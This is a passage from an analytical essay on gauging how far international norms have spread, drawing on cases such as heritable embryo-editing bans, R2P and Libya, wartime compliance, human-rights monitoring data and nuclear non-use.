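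Similar wording in several countries suggests that legislators copied from one another or from a common source. Nigeria's clause on cloning matches South Africa's almost word for word. Zambia's is close, but the words "gametes, zygotes or embryos" are in the wrong paragraph and make no sense there. Burundi's health law and Congo's research guidelines both forbid genetic manipulation that would "denature the human species". Copying is some evidence of a cascade, since it shows a rule spreading to countries that may not have debated it themselves. For the same reason, it is poor evidence that officials understand the rule or would enforce it. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organization adopts a rule and carries on as before. The wording alone cannot show that this has happened in any of these countries, and where no clinic attempts heritable editing, officials have no occasion to enforce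 the rule.

China provides the best-known test of enforcement. According to the review *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, its guidelines already prohibited heritable editing for reproduction when the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had produced edited twins. The guidelines did not prevent the births, but a court later sentenced him to three years in prison for "illegal medical practice", an offense that concerns practicing medicine without a license. China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. A simple count of countries that prohibit heritable editing would have included China both before and after this change.

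The most important evidence of the norm's stage is whether the countries that accept it could do what it forbids. As many countries ban heritable editing as have joined the nuclear ban treaty, but none of that treaty's members has nuclear weapons. By contrast, some countries that ban heritable editing have scientists who might otherwise attempt it. Britain, China, Japan and the United States all allow scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory but forbid using them to start a pregnancy. An older survey, reported in *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, found that 13 of 14 countries permissive toward embryonic stem cell research prohibited heritable modification.

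Still, the critical states for embryo editing are harder to list than those for nuclear weapons, because clinics can move to other countries. In November 2026 Emma McDonald Kennedy of the Center for Genetics and Society described an investigation into "three-person IVF", a fertility technique that the United States prohibits. Clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to foreign patients. A few countries with no rules could therefore undermine a ban that every major scientific power had adopted.

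States also give up little by banning the technique while it remains unsafe. Doctors cannot confirm that an edit has reached every cell of an embryo without destroying the embryo, and embryo testing already helps many families at risk of passing on a serious disorder. India's guidelines prohibit germline therapy "under the present state of knowledge". *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that the organizers of a 2018 summit on genome editing likewise judged the risks too great for clinical trials at that time but wanted to define a path toward them. Some states may therefore believe that nobody should ever edit future generations, while others may believe only that nobody should do it yet.

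The narrower norm, against heritable editing with current methods, has probably reached the cascade stage among countries with advanced embryo research. The permanent version has weaker support. At South Africa's national dialogue in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should extend to heritable editing. People do not usually argue against a norm that everyone takes for granted. The laws will be better evidence of support for the permanent norm once editing is safe enough that keeping them means refusing a treatment that works.

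## What states say: votes, statements and silence

A treaty or statute shows that a government has accepted a rule, but rarely shows why. Votes and speeches often do, and they also cover states that have signed nothing and passed no law. Scholars use the word "concordance" for how far states affirm a norm in what they say and sign.

Stimmer disagrees with Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon about whose words to count. She says they measure concordance in the reports of international organizations and international advocacy groups, and objects that states' own reactions matter at least as much. For judging a norm's stage she is probably right, because advocates write enthusiastic reports about a proposed norm long before most governments take an interest in it.

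### Turning talk into data

Votes in the UN General Assembly are the easiest statements to count. Every member votes yes, votes no or abstains on the same text, so researchers can calculate how often two states agree, or track support for a yearly resolution over time. However, a vote covers the whole text, so the vote on the 2005 declaration on cloning made opposition to cloning babies look weaker than it was.

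A yes vote from a state that approves almost everything is weak evidence that it supports a norm, but a no or an abstention from that state is worth investigating. Two states that nearly always vote yes will also have similar voting records, even if they have little else in common. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models from United Nations Voting* (2026) had AI language models vote on 5,555 contested resolutions that the Assembly had adopted. GPT-5 voted yes on 97.3 percent of them and agreed most with Timor-Leste, scoring 0.982 out of 1, probably because both vote yes nearly all the time.

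Speeches contain more information than votes but take more work to analyze. In hand coding, one person assigns each statement to a category under written rules, and a second person codes some of the same statements to check that the rules give consistent answers. Keyword searches are faster, but they find only mentions, and a government may mention a norm in order to attack it. Language models can help distinguish support from opposition. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) started from all 1,138 General Assembly speeches of 2002 to 2007 and examined the 200 that best matched the relevant topics. It found one narrative in favor of the Iraq war, one against it and one neutral, which a count of the word "Iraq" would have mixed together.

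In *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, Peez and Scherzinger (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to trace attitudes to UN sanctions. They kept the Security Council speeches that contained words such as "sanctions" or "embargo", then removed those about sanctions that states impose without the Council's authority, which left 6,044 speeches. The model scored each speech 1 if the speaker supported sanctions, −1 if opposed and 0 if neutral.

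Britain, France and the United States supported UN sanctions throughout. Russia moved from careful support in the 1990s to open opposition, starting between about 2011 and 2014. China moved from relative neutrality to more open opposition around 2021 or 2022. Non-Western members of the Security Council still supported UN sanctions on balance, so Russian and Chinese opposition had not spread widely.

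To check the model, one of the researchers and an assistant coded 100 speeches by hand. The model's accuracy was 76.4 percent. Random errors at that rate would make a trend harder to see, but systematic errors could create a false one. If the model tends to score guarded language as neutral, a delegation that only became blunter would seem to have changed its position. The hand-coded sample, about three speeches per year, is too small to rule this out. In Russia's case, other evidence supports the model's result, since Russia used its veto in 2023 to end UN sanctions on Mali.

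The choice of model may matter too. In the General Assembly exercise, DeepSeek voted against 44.8 percent of the resolutions and GPT-5 against only 1.2 percent. Voting is a different task from classifying someone else's speech, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating any such classification with models from several companies. Peez and Scherzinger repeated theirs with a second model, also from OpenAI.

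Their scores also don't record exactly what a speaker objected to. In October 2022, a Russian diplomat told the Council that tighter sanctions on North Korea would be a "dead end". The diplomat may have been objecting to one measure or to sanctions in general, and these objections have very different implications for the norm.

### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) proposed that when states argue over a norm, the effect on the norm depends on what the argument is about. Some scholars had thought that any public challenge weakened a norm, while others thought argument could strengthen it by letting people work out its meaning.

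In an application dispute, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. For example, a government that describes its whale hunt as scientific research, and therefore outside the ban on commercial whaling, is disputing how the ban applies. In a validity dispute, someone argues that the norm should not bind anyone. A government that sees nothing wrong with commercial whaling is disputing the validity of the ban.

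Disputes over how to apply a norm are normal, because drafters cannot foresee every case. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more of them when a norm is vague or requires states to act, and fewer when it is a precise prohibition. Restraint norms are prohibitions, so constant dispute over how to apply a clearly worded one is more suspicious than the same level of dispute over a duty to help.

Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the idea on six cases. Four were contemporary:

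- the prohibition of torture
- the responsibility to protect (R2P), the principle that other states should step in when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities
- the duty to prosecute, as built into the International Criminal Court
- the moratorium on commercial whaling

The other two cases were historical: privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade, and the transatlantic slave trade. The study found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of their core claims. Norms stay robust when challengers dispute only how they are applied, provided the dispute does not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, challengers went on to dispute a norm's validity when they thought the institutions treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

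Six cases are too few to show whether validity disputes come before or after a norm starts to weaken. As Stimmer points out, a government trying to persuade others will normally appeal to norms they already accept. It therefore has little reason to attack a strong norm openly, so validity disputes may be partly a symptom of a norm that was already weakening. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, also warn that speakers can disguise a deeper challenge to a norm's validity as an argument about its application. They give the example of conservative US administrations that used the language of human rights to challenge women's reproductive rights.

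The number of states that join a challenge also matters. African governments began to challenge the duty to prosecute after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. Their objections became more radical and spread across the continent. The American challenge to the torture ban in the early 2000s did not spread, even though it came from a much more powerful state. Lesch and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how the institutions responded. The UN's committee on torture left room for argument, while the Court and the Security Council were unresponsive to their African critics.

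What states argue about is often better evidence of a norm's stage than how much they argue. While a norm is emerging, states are likely to argue about whether to accept it at all. As it spreads, more of their arguments are likely to be about how it applies to particular cases. If states that once accepted the norm start to question its validity, it is probably in decline. Speeches made during decline may sound much like those made during emergence, so an analyst needs to know the norm's history to tell the two stages apart.

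### Agreement on the norm and agreement on the action

A researcher must decide what a norm's core claims are in order to separate the two types of dispute. Stimmer objects that this leaves too much to the researcher's judgment, and notes that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concede that the boundary is "muddy". She instead asks whether states agree on the norm that justifies an action, which she calls the frame, and whether they agree on the action that follows, which she calls the claim.

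| | States agree on the action | States disagree on the action |
|---|---|---|
| **States agree on the justifying norm** | *Norm clarification.* After the attacks of September 2001, most states accepted that self-defense justified American strikes on Afghanistan. | *Norm recognition.* Before the 2003 Iraq war, the Security Council's permanent members all relied on Resolution 1441 but disagreed about whether it called for an invasion. |
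| **States disagree on the justifying norm** | *Norm neglect.* In 2011 the Council let a no-fly zone over Libya go ahead without agreeing on the reason. | *Norm impasse.* The United States recognized Kosovo as a unique case, while Russia insisted on Serbia's territorial integrity. |

In practice, the two approaches are closer than the objection implies. *International Norm Disputes* codes a statement that ranks another norm above R2P as a validity dispute, and one that challenges the measures taken as an application dispute. Stimmer accepts that, under these rules, her four outcomes correspond to the four combinations of the two dispute types.

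Her main addition is the argument that agreement on a norm lasts longer than agreement on an action. A state that has agreed only to an action can later say that the circumstances were special, but a state that has accepted a norm for one kind of case has to explain itself if it rejects the norm in the next. In 2002, for example, the United States sought a general exemption from the International Criminal Court for its soldiers on UN missions. After it came to accept that Article 16 of the court's statute governed the matter, other states pointed to the article's negotiating history, which did not support an automatically renewed exemption, and the United States had to settle for one year.

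Some disputes are about the facts of a case rather than the norm or what it requires. When the United States struck Syrian forces in 2017 over a chemical attack, Russia questioned whether the Syrian government was responsible, but not the ban on chemical weapons. Such disputes do less damage to a norm, because the parties might have agreed if they had accepted the same facts.

### The no-fly zone over Libya

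In early 2011, protests against Muammar Gaddafi grew into an uprising. His forces retook several Libyan cities with indiscriminate violence, and he promised the rebels in Benghazi "no mercy". On 12 March the Arab League asked for a no-fly zone. Five days later the Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which banned flights over Libya and authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) records a vote of ten to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining.

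The result surprised many observers because Russia and China had a history of opposing humanitarian interventions in the name of sovereignty, and either could have vetoed this one. Hehir (2024) recalls that scholars celebrated the resolution as conclusive proof that R2P had progressed through the stages of the norm life cycle.

The reasons that states gave do not support that conclusion. Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, compares those reasons with the resolution's text. The resolution mentions the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their people, but it does not mention any such responsibility for the Council. It authorizes force under the heading "protection of civilians", a term from peacekeeping. Peacekeepers are supposed to be impartial and to have the host government's consent, which Gaddafi had not given.

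China's ambassador reaffirmed Libya's sovereignty and China's opposition to the use of force. He said China had abstained because of the special circumstances and the wishes of the Arab League and the African Union. Russia also cited the Arab League's request, and complained that nobody had explained the operation's limits. Even France, Britain and the United States, which supported the resolution, spoke of protecting civilians without naming R2P as their legal justification.

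Since China and Russia had not accepted a general norm, they could treat Libya as an exception. They later resisted Council action on the mass atrocities in Syria, arguing that the coalition in Libya had gone beyond the agreed no-fly zone by toppling the government. In *Norm Neglect*, Stimmer (2025) concludes that the episode weakened R2P, partly because the resolution blurred the line between it and the protection of civilians, and partly because the coalition's conduct made R2P less acceptable.

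Even on the action itself, there was less agreement than the label "norm neglect" suggests. Stimmer counts an abstention in the Security Council as agreement. That is reasonable for China and Russia, which chose not to use their vetoes, but it fits Brazil, Germany and India poorly, because they had no veto and the resolution already had ten votes when it needed only nine. Germany told the Council that it had decided not to support the resolution and would send no forces. The Hindu reported that senior American officials called the Indian mission before the vote to ask for a yes instead of an abstention, so they probably did not regard the two as equivalent.

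Germany and Brazil both wanted the violence against Libyan civilians to stop but doubted that force would help. Because they seem to have shared the aim, their position looks more like norm recognition than norm neglect. The case counts as norm neglect mainly if the analyst focuses on the five permanent members. That focus is defensible for studying what the Council will authorize, but less so for studying how far a norm has spread among states.

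### Reading silence

States say little about a norm before it emerges and after they take it for granted, so an analyst cannot tell these two situations apart by counting mentions. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann observe that norms often become visible only when someone violates or contests them.

Silence about a norm can mean that states take it for granted or that they have never adopted it. One way to tell which is to see whether other states object when a government challenges the norm, since few would bother to defend a standard they had not adopted. In the autumn of 2002, the Bush administration argued that it could attack Iraq in preventive self-defense. France and several other states objected, and the United States dropped the argument and relied on Resolution 1441. Their objections suggest that they took the existing limits on self-defense seriously, even if they had rarely mentioned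 them.

Stimmer offers a rule for cases without such a test. She reads a state's silence as indecision while several interpretations of a norm compete, and as tacit approval once one interpretation looks likely to prevail or has no clear rival. The reasoning comes from customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as law. A state can escape a new customary rule only by objecting consistently, so a government that dislikes an interpretation has good reason to say so.

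The rule works badly for identifying a tipping point, because the analyst must already know whether an interpretation is becoming dominant. Stimmer defines widespread agreement using Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of all states, including the critical ones. Suppose that 64 of the UN's 193 members endorse an interpretation, 9 reject it and 120 say nothing. If one of the silent states endorses it, the total passes a third, and a mechanical reading of the rule would count the other 119 as approving. Measured support would jump from 33 to 95 percent. Stimmer does not apply the rule this mechanically, but any version of it will exaggerate how suddenly a norm spreads.

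Her assumption about motives does not always hold either. A small delegation may not follow the debate, and a dependent ally may prefer not to contradict its protector. If the proposed rule exists only in a treaty, states that have not joined the treaty are not bound by the rule and may see no need to object.

Libya is also a difficult case for the rule. France, Britain and the United States had an obvious opportunity to invoke R2P but did not. They most likely left it out on purpose, because Western governments had long been careful to avoid any obligation to intervene. Their silence reflected neither indecision about whether to act nor approval of R2P as a legal duty. Silence is most informative when a state had both an occasion and a reason to speak, and even then the analyst has to work out what the state was avoiding.

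### What a consensus can hide

The General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, which diplomats call consensus. This means only that no member insisted on a vote, so there is no record of who would have voted against.

Negotiators often reach consensus by choosing words that each side can interpret in its own way. The Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in September 2024, urges states to refrain from "unilateral economic measures not in accordance with international law". Many governments consider all sanctions without UN approval illegal, so they read the sentence as condemning American sanctions. The United States considers its sanctions lawful, so it can accept the same sentence. A recorded vote had revealed the split eleven months earlier, when the UN Human Rights Council renewed the mandate of an expert who investigates the harm such sanctions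 do. China, Cuba, India and South Africa voted in favor, while the United States, Britain and France voted against.

R2P had a similar history. World leaders endorsed it at a UN summit in 2005, but only in the abstract. An observer who relied on the summit document might have concluded too early that the norm had cascaded. When the Security Council considered applying R2P to Darfur, support was much more equivocal, especially from Russia and China. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon later divided R2P into three parts and concentrated on promoting the least controversial, each state's duty to protect its own population. The 2005 consensus was good evidence that states supported this duty, but not that they supported outside intervention.

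Delegates often explain their positions after a consensus decision, and those explanations usually reveal more about their states' views than the adopted text does. A recorded vote on a similar text is even more useful because it shows which states objected, as the UN's votes on autonomous weapons do.

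## Compliance rates

Actors can easily say they support a norm, so most people want to check their words against their conduct. Rousseau separates commitment, which is agreeing to abide by a norm, from compliance, which is following it. A compliance rate is the share of occasions on which actors followed the rule. Comparing it with a separate measure of the norm shows how much restraint accompanies the norm.

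### What to divide by

Choosing the denominator for a compliance rate is difficult. Suppose that in a given year, ten of 190 states are at war, four of those ten have poison gas, and one uses it. Compliance with the ban on gas is 99.5 percent among all states, 90 percent among states at war, and 75 percent among states at war that have gas. If only two of those four faced an enemy that could not retaliate with gas, and the state that used gas was one of them, the rate among those two is 50 percent.

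The last figure is the most informative about the norm because most of the other states would have behaved the same way without it. The denominator should therefore be the number of occasions when an actor could break the rule and had something to gain from doing so.

Occasions to comply with a norm are easier to count when the norm requires an action than when it prohibits one. Simmons and Jo mention that the political scientist Susan Hyde treats election monitoring as an international norm because so many states practice it. Every national election is an occasion to invite observers, and researchers can identify these occasions by election date. No comparable event marks the days when a government could have used a weapon but didn't.

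One way to find occasions when governments were tempted to break a norm is to search the archives for crises in which leaders discussed breaking it. This method is biased against the strongest norms, because leaders who take a prohibition for granted may never discuss breaking it, and the count then misses good examples of restraint. It is safer to judge temptation by the circumstances, asking what a government with no scruples would have gained by breaking the norm. This takes judgment, and two careful researchers could easily produce different lists.

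They could also disagree about what counts as one occasion. A navy that meets a thousand merchant ships in a war and illegally sinks fifty has a compliance rate of 95 percent if each ship counts as an occasion, but zero if the whole war counts as one.

### Three rules in the Second World War

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared norms with conduct in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), and took care to measure the norms first. He studied three rules from the years between the world wars, which restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of chemical weapons. He scored each on three qualities:

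- **Specificity:** how clearly the rule defined what it prohibited.
- **Durability:** how long the rule had existed and how well it had withstood challenges.
- **Concordance:** how widely states affirmed the rule.

The submarine rule ranked strongest of the three. A 1936 protocol, accepted by all the main naval powers, required a submarine to make sure that a merchant ship's passengers and crew were safe before sinking it, with narrow exceptions. The chemical weapons rule ranked second. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had recently used gas in Ethiopia. The bombing rule was the weakest. Lawyers had drafted a code for air warfare in 1923 that never became binding, and some strategists argued that the threat of bombing cities would deter wars or end them quickly.

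The submarine rule collapsed first in the Second World War. If stronger norms produced more restraint, submarine warfare should have seen the most restraint and bombing the least. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain declared war, apparently because its commander mistook the liner for a warship, and Germany then lifted its restrictions in stages. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities at first, but later bombed them on an enormous scale. They never used gas against each other, although both had prepared to.

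Legro found that military culture (each armed service's beliefs about how to fight) predicted these outcomes better than the strength of the norms. The German navy saw submarines as a weapon against trade and pressed for permission to use them that way. The British navy was devoted to battleships and had much less interest in raiding merchant ships. Britain's air force considered bombing the enemy's homeland its main purpose. Armies generally disliked gas, which did not suit the kind of war they wanted to fight.

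Ranking the three norms by wartime compliance would put the chemical weapons ban first and the submarine rule last, although the submarine rule had been the clearest and most widely accepted. This may be partly because states were tempted to break some norms more often than others. A navy organized to attack trade is tempted to break the submarine rule every time it sights a freighter, while an army that dislikes gas is rarely tempted to use it.

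The chemical weapons ban may still have had an effect. Armies may have neglected gas partly because they expected the ban to hold, in which case the norm helped create the culture that Legro treats as a competing explanation. Fear of retaliation in kind may also explain the restraint. Three rules in one war are too few to establish how often culture outweighs international norms, but they are enough to show that a stronger norm can have a lower compliance rate than a weaker one.

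### When monitors become stricter

Researchers can count only the violations that somebody detects. Everyone could see the bombing of a city, but governments usually hide torture and secret killings.

Suppose that actual abuses in a country fall from 100 a year to 80, while monitors improve and detect 60 percent of them instead of 30 percent. Recorded abuses rise from 30 to 48, a 60 percent increase, even though actual abuses have fallen by a fifth. Recorded abuses would fall only if the detection rate stayed below 37.5 percent. Dividing the recorded figures by the detection rates would correct them, but nobody knows those rates.

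Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that this problem has distorted decades of research on state repression, which covers killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Much of the data comes from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, which researchers convert into grades. Average grades barely changed over 35 years, which Fariss attributes to a changing standard of accountability, in which monitors look harder for abuse, look in more places and classify more acts as abuse.

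Changes in reporting can make it hard to tell whether compliance has changed. The section on torture in the State Department's Guatemala reports had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. One widely used dataset coded torture there as frequent in 1981, less common in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Torture may have increased after 1991, or the later report may have described it more fully. Amnesty International did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents had been carrying them out since the 1960s.

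To separate changes in conduct from changes in reporting, Fariss uses a latent-variable model, which estimates something unobservable from several imperfect indicators of it. Let *θ* be a country's true respect for these rights in a given year. The probability that a source gives the country grade *k* or worse is

*F*(*α*ₖ − *βθ*)

where *F* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number *β* measures how closely the source's grades follow true conduct. The cut point *α*ₖ marks the border between one grade and the next. If *α*ₖ rises, a country whose conduct has not changed becomes more likely to receive a bad grade.

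Earlier models kept the cut points fixed. Fariss lets them change from year to year for the eight indicators based on annual reports, but keeps them fixed for five others that record extreme events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Researchers revise those five records when new evidence emerges, whereas Amnesty and the State Department don't revise old annual reports. The extreme events therefore serve as a stable baseline. If these events become rarer while the annual grades stay the same, Fariss infers that the graders have become stricter.

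If the cut points are fixed, average respect for these rights hardly improves. If they can move, it declines from 1949 until the late 1970s and then improves through 2010. The second model also fits the data better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It leads by 1,321 points on the measure Fariss uses, where a gap of 5 or 10 is already substantial. Grades for political imprisonment, however, showed no trend in strictness. This is plausible because Amnesty began as a campaign for political prisoners and had looked for them carefully from the start.

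Cingranelli and Filippov (2018) objected in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* that the improvement came almost entirely from the records of mass killing. When they replaced every indicator of lesser abuses, including torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, the model produced the same upward trend. Their *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* reports similar results from the five mass-killing indicators alone. When they allowed all the indicators to have a similar influence, the improvement disappeared.

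In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) replied that critics had misunderstood where the standard changes. They focused on how academics turn reports into grades, but Fariss's argument concerns how monitors produce the reports. Fariss also defended treating mass killing and lesser abuses as parts of one underlying process, and presented simulations and further models that again showed improvement.

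The test with random numbers is less damaging than it sounds, because Fariss meant the mass-killing records to anchor the trend. But it shows how much depends on the assumption that other abuses decline along with massacres. If governments gave up massacres but tortured as much as before, torture grades would stay the same, and the model would tend to attribute this to stricter monitoring. Governments sometimes change methods. Fariss mentions that the authorities in the Philippines began to make opponents disappear to avoid scrutiny of other abuses. The alternative model also has a weakness, because it gives more influence to the annual reports whose consistency is in doubt.

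There is therefore fairly good evidence that the worst abuses have become rarer, but Fariss's scores are weak evidence about any single lesser abuse, such as torture. Anyone studying the norm against one practice needs data on that practice and a way to check whether monitors have changed how they look for it.

The dispute also affects research on treaties. Several studies found that states which ratified human rights treaties later committed more abuses than those that had not. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2018) finds that ratification is associated with greater respect for rights once the model accounts for stricter monitoring. Stricter monitoring may also have affected Hathaway's finding on torture, because torture scores are among the indicators whose standard shifted. Fariss's result is still a correlation, so it has the same selection problem as the earlier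 ones.

A change in the standard that monitors apply can be evidence of a norm's progress. As a norm spreads, monitors become more numerous, gain access to prisons, and begin to object to treatment they once overlooked. Recorded violations may therefore rise fastest during a cascade, and the increase could be misread as a sign that the norm is failing.

### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody could have missed a violation. If any compliance record can prove that a norm is strong, this one should.

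A record of zero violations proves little when a norm has rarely been tested. Suppose a historian lists twenty crises in which a government with nuclear weapons could have gained something by using them, and none were used. The number is illustrative, as scholars have no agreed list. If the crises were independent and the chance of use in each was *p*, the probability that all twenty would pass without use is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, zero violations in twenty crises is therefore compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 such crises without a violation.

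The crises are also probably not independent, because the same few governments appear in most of them and leaders in each one knew how the earlier ones had ended. They therefore provide less information than twenty independent crises would, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

Even if the true rate were zero, the record would not show that a norm was responsible. The most common explanation is that leaders did not use nuclear weapons because they feared nuclear retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) accepts that deterrence explains the two superpowers' restraint toward each other from about the late 1950s, when the United States became vulnerable to a Soviet attack, but points out that it does not explain restraint in several wars against opponents that could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Vietnam or in the Gulf War of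 1991, Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan.

Non-nuclear states have also attacked nuclear ones. China fought American forces in Korea, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. In 1991 Iraq fired on Israel and on American forces, even though Israel and the United States had about 20,000 nuclear warheads between them. Tannenwald suggests that such governments may have been confident that widespread disapproval would prevent a nuclear response. Deterrence also does not easily explain why countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which could have built nuclear weapons and had no American guarantee of protection, did not build them.

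Her explanation for the record of non-use is a taboo, by which she means a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong. She argues that the taboo made nuclear use less likely and that an account without it is incomplete, but she does not claim that it explains most of the record.

T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* summarizes his view that nuclear-armed states deter themselves because the horrific consequences of a nuclear attack would greatly damage the reputation of any state responsible. On this account, restraint is prudent, and leaders might abandon it if the military gain became large enough.

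The three explanations imply different stages for the norm. If deterrence alone explains compliance, there need be no norm at all. A tradition maintained by concern for reputation resembles the cascade stage, and a full taboo would mean internalization. Yet all three predict the same past compliance rate, and their predictions differ mainly for a crisis in which retaliation was impossible and the military benefit was large.

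Wars against non-nuclear opponents come closest to that test, but there are few of them. Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands, Afghanistan and the Gulf make five, and finding no violations in five cases is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 45 percent. Some may not belong on the list. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union was allied with the other side and already had a few bombs. It is doubtful that nuclear weapons could have helped Britain recapture the Falklands, whose inhabitants were British subjects. Practical obstacles, such as a shortage of bombs or aircraft, could also explain restraint in the early years.

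Tannenwald replies that such material factors may not be independent of the norm. Public opinion, for example, makes using nuclear weapons politically damaging only if the public objects to them. This is a fair point, but it makes the explanations harder to separate, since evidence that using the weapons would damage a state's reputation supports both the tradition and the taboo.

Leaders' private statements are more useful evidence of a norm than the outcome. Tannenwald therefore compares American decisions in four wars, from the attack on Japan in 1945 to the Gulf War. The official British history of the Falklands War says that nuclear use may have appeared in an early draft of a paper on options before someone removed it, and that the government never seriously considered it. That fits a taboo better than a weighing of consequences, although a government might also quickly dismiss an option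 it considered useless. Ordinary citizens may feel the prohibition less strongly than officials. The survey experiment *Atomic Aversion* found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans.

The compliance record also cannot show when the norm developed. Tannenwald acknowledges that the non-use of nuclear weapons was not a true taboo at first and became more like one over time, yet the compliance rate was 100 percent throughout. An analyst who relied on that rate would have seen no difference between the early 1950s and the 1990s, although leaders had come to regard the weapons very differently.

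A state can comply perfectly with a narrow rule and still cause the harm the rule was supposed to prevent. The United States used no nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but its aircraft dropped conventional bombs with a combined tonnage equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have protected conventional weapons from criticism by making them seem acceptable in comparison.

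### When violations lead to decay

Neither perfect compliance nor a violation proves how strong or weak a norm is. In a 2012 article, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied why some international norms disappear. As Simmons and Jo report the article, a norm degenerates when non-compliance becomes the rule rather than the exception, and open violation that goes unpunished sets off the erosion.

Researchers cannot apply the first part of this without a sound basis for choosing which states to count. If they count every state, violations of a ban on some weapon will nearly always look rare, because most states never have a reason to use it. If they count only states that were able and tempted to use the weapon, the same violations might make up the majority of cases. Even then, no particular percentage marks the point at which a norm collapses. Simmons and Jo agree with Richard Price, who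 studies norms on weapons, that no numerical rule can determine how much state practice makes a norm settled.

How other states respond to violations helps explain why norms with similar compliance rates can have different futures. States that punish a violation show that they still expect compliance. If they do not punish it, governments that had complied reluctantly learn that they can stop, and each new violation makes the next one easier.

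The submarine rule seems to fit this pattern. Germany broke it, and the United States soon adopted the same practice in the Pacific. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol but did not base his sentence on those violations, citing similar British and American conduct. The protocol remained in force.

No government has yet broken the norm against using nuclear weapons. If one did so after 20 crises without nuclear use, the compliance rate would fall only from 100 to about 95 percent. The norm's survival would depend far more on whether other governments punished the violator.

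## How violators justify themselves and how others react

To judge what a violation means for a norm, an analyst needs to know how the violator explained it and how other states responded. The political scientists Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie made the classic argument for this in 1986. A single contrary event can refute a law of nature, but not a norm. Drunk drivers break the law against drunk driving without refuting it, and this may hold even if half the population drives drunk. Whether violations undermine the law depends largely on how the community judges them and responds. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, notes that researchers now widely share this premise.

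Kratochwil and Ruggie give an example from trade. After the unrest of May 1968, France took emergency measures against imports and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". The measures had no legal basis under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, but France's partners accepted the plea. Kratochwil and Ruggie disagree with scholars who treated the episode as a sign that governments no longer respected the rules. They point out that France asked to be excused, which a government has no reason to do if it thinks the rules have lapsed.

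This reasoning could make a norm impossible to refute, since both compliance and excused violations count as support for it. Kratochwil and Ruggie do accept that conduct alone can refute a norm when violations are widespread, persistent and unexcused. In less extreme cases, an analyst should decide which excuses would count against the norm before reading them.

### The rule in Nicaragua v. United States

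The International Court of Justice adopted similar reasoning in the same year. In early 1984 the United States had mined Nicaraguan waters and attacked ports and oil installations. It had also armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica against Nicaraguan attack. The Court had to decide whether customary international law prohibited the use of force, even though states often use force.

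Under paragraph 186 of the judgment, a customary rule can exist despite violations. States' conduct must be generally, but not perfectly, consistent with the rule, and states must generally treat inconsistent conduct as a breach, not as a sign that a new rule has replaced it. If a state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule, it confirms the rule, whether or not the defense is valid.

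The Court rejected the American defense. El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack, or ask for American help, until August 1984, nearly three years after the United States began its activities. Honduras and Costa Rica wrote to the Court without mentioning an armed attack or collective self-defense. The Court also found that the American measures were unnecessary, because El Salvador's government had repelled the rebels' main offensive months before the measures began. Under the Court's own test, the American defense still confirmed the ban on force even though it failed.

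However, paragraph 184 of the judgment holds that states' declared recognition of a rule cannot make it customary unless practice confirms it. The test also establishes only that a norm exists, not whether it is still spreading or already taken for granted.

### A scale of responses

The violator's response is a better indication of the norm's stage. The table ranks seven responses roughly by how much the violator concedes to the norm. Silence comes last because the violator may be conceding nothing, or may not have been asked for an explanation.

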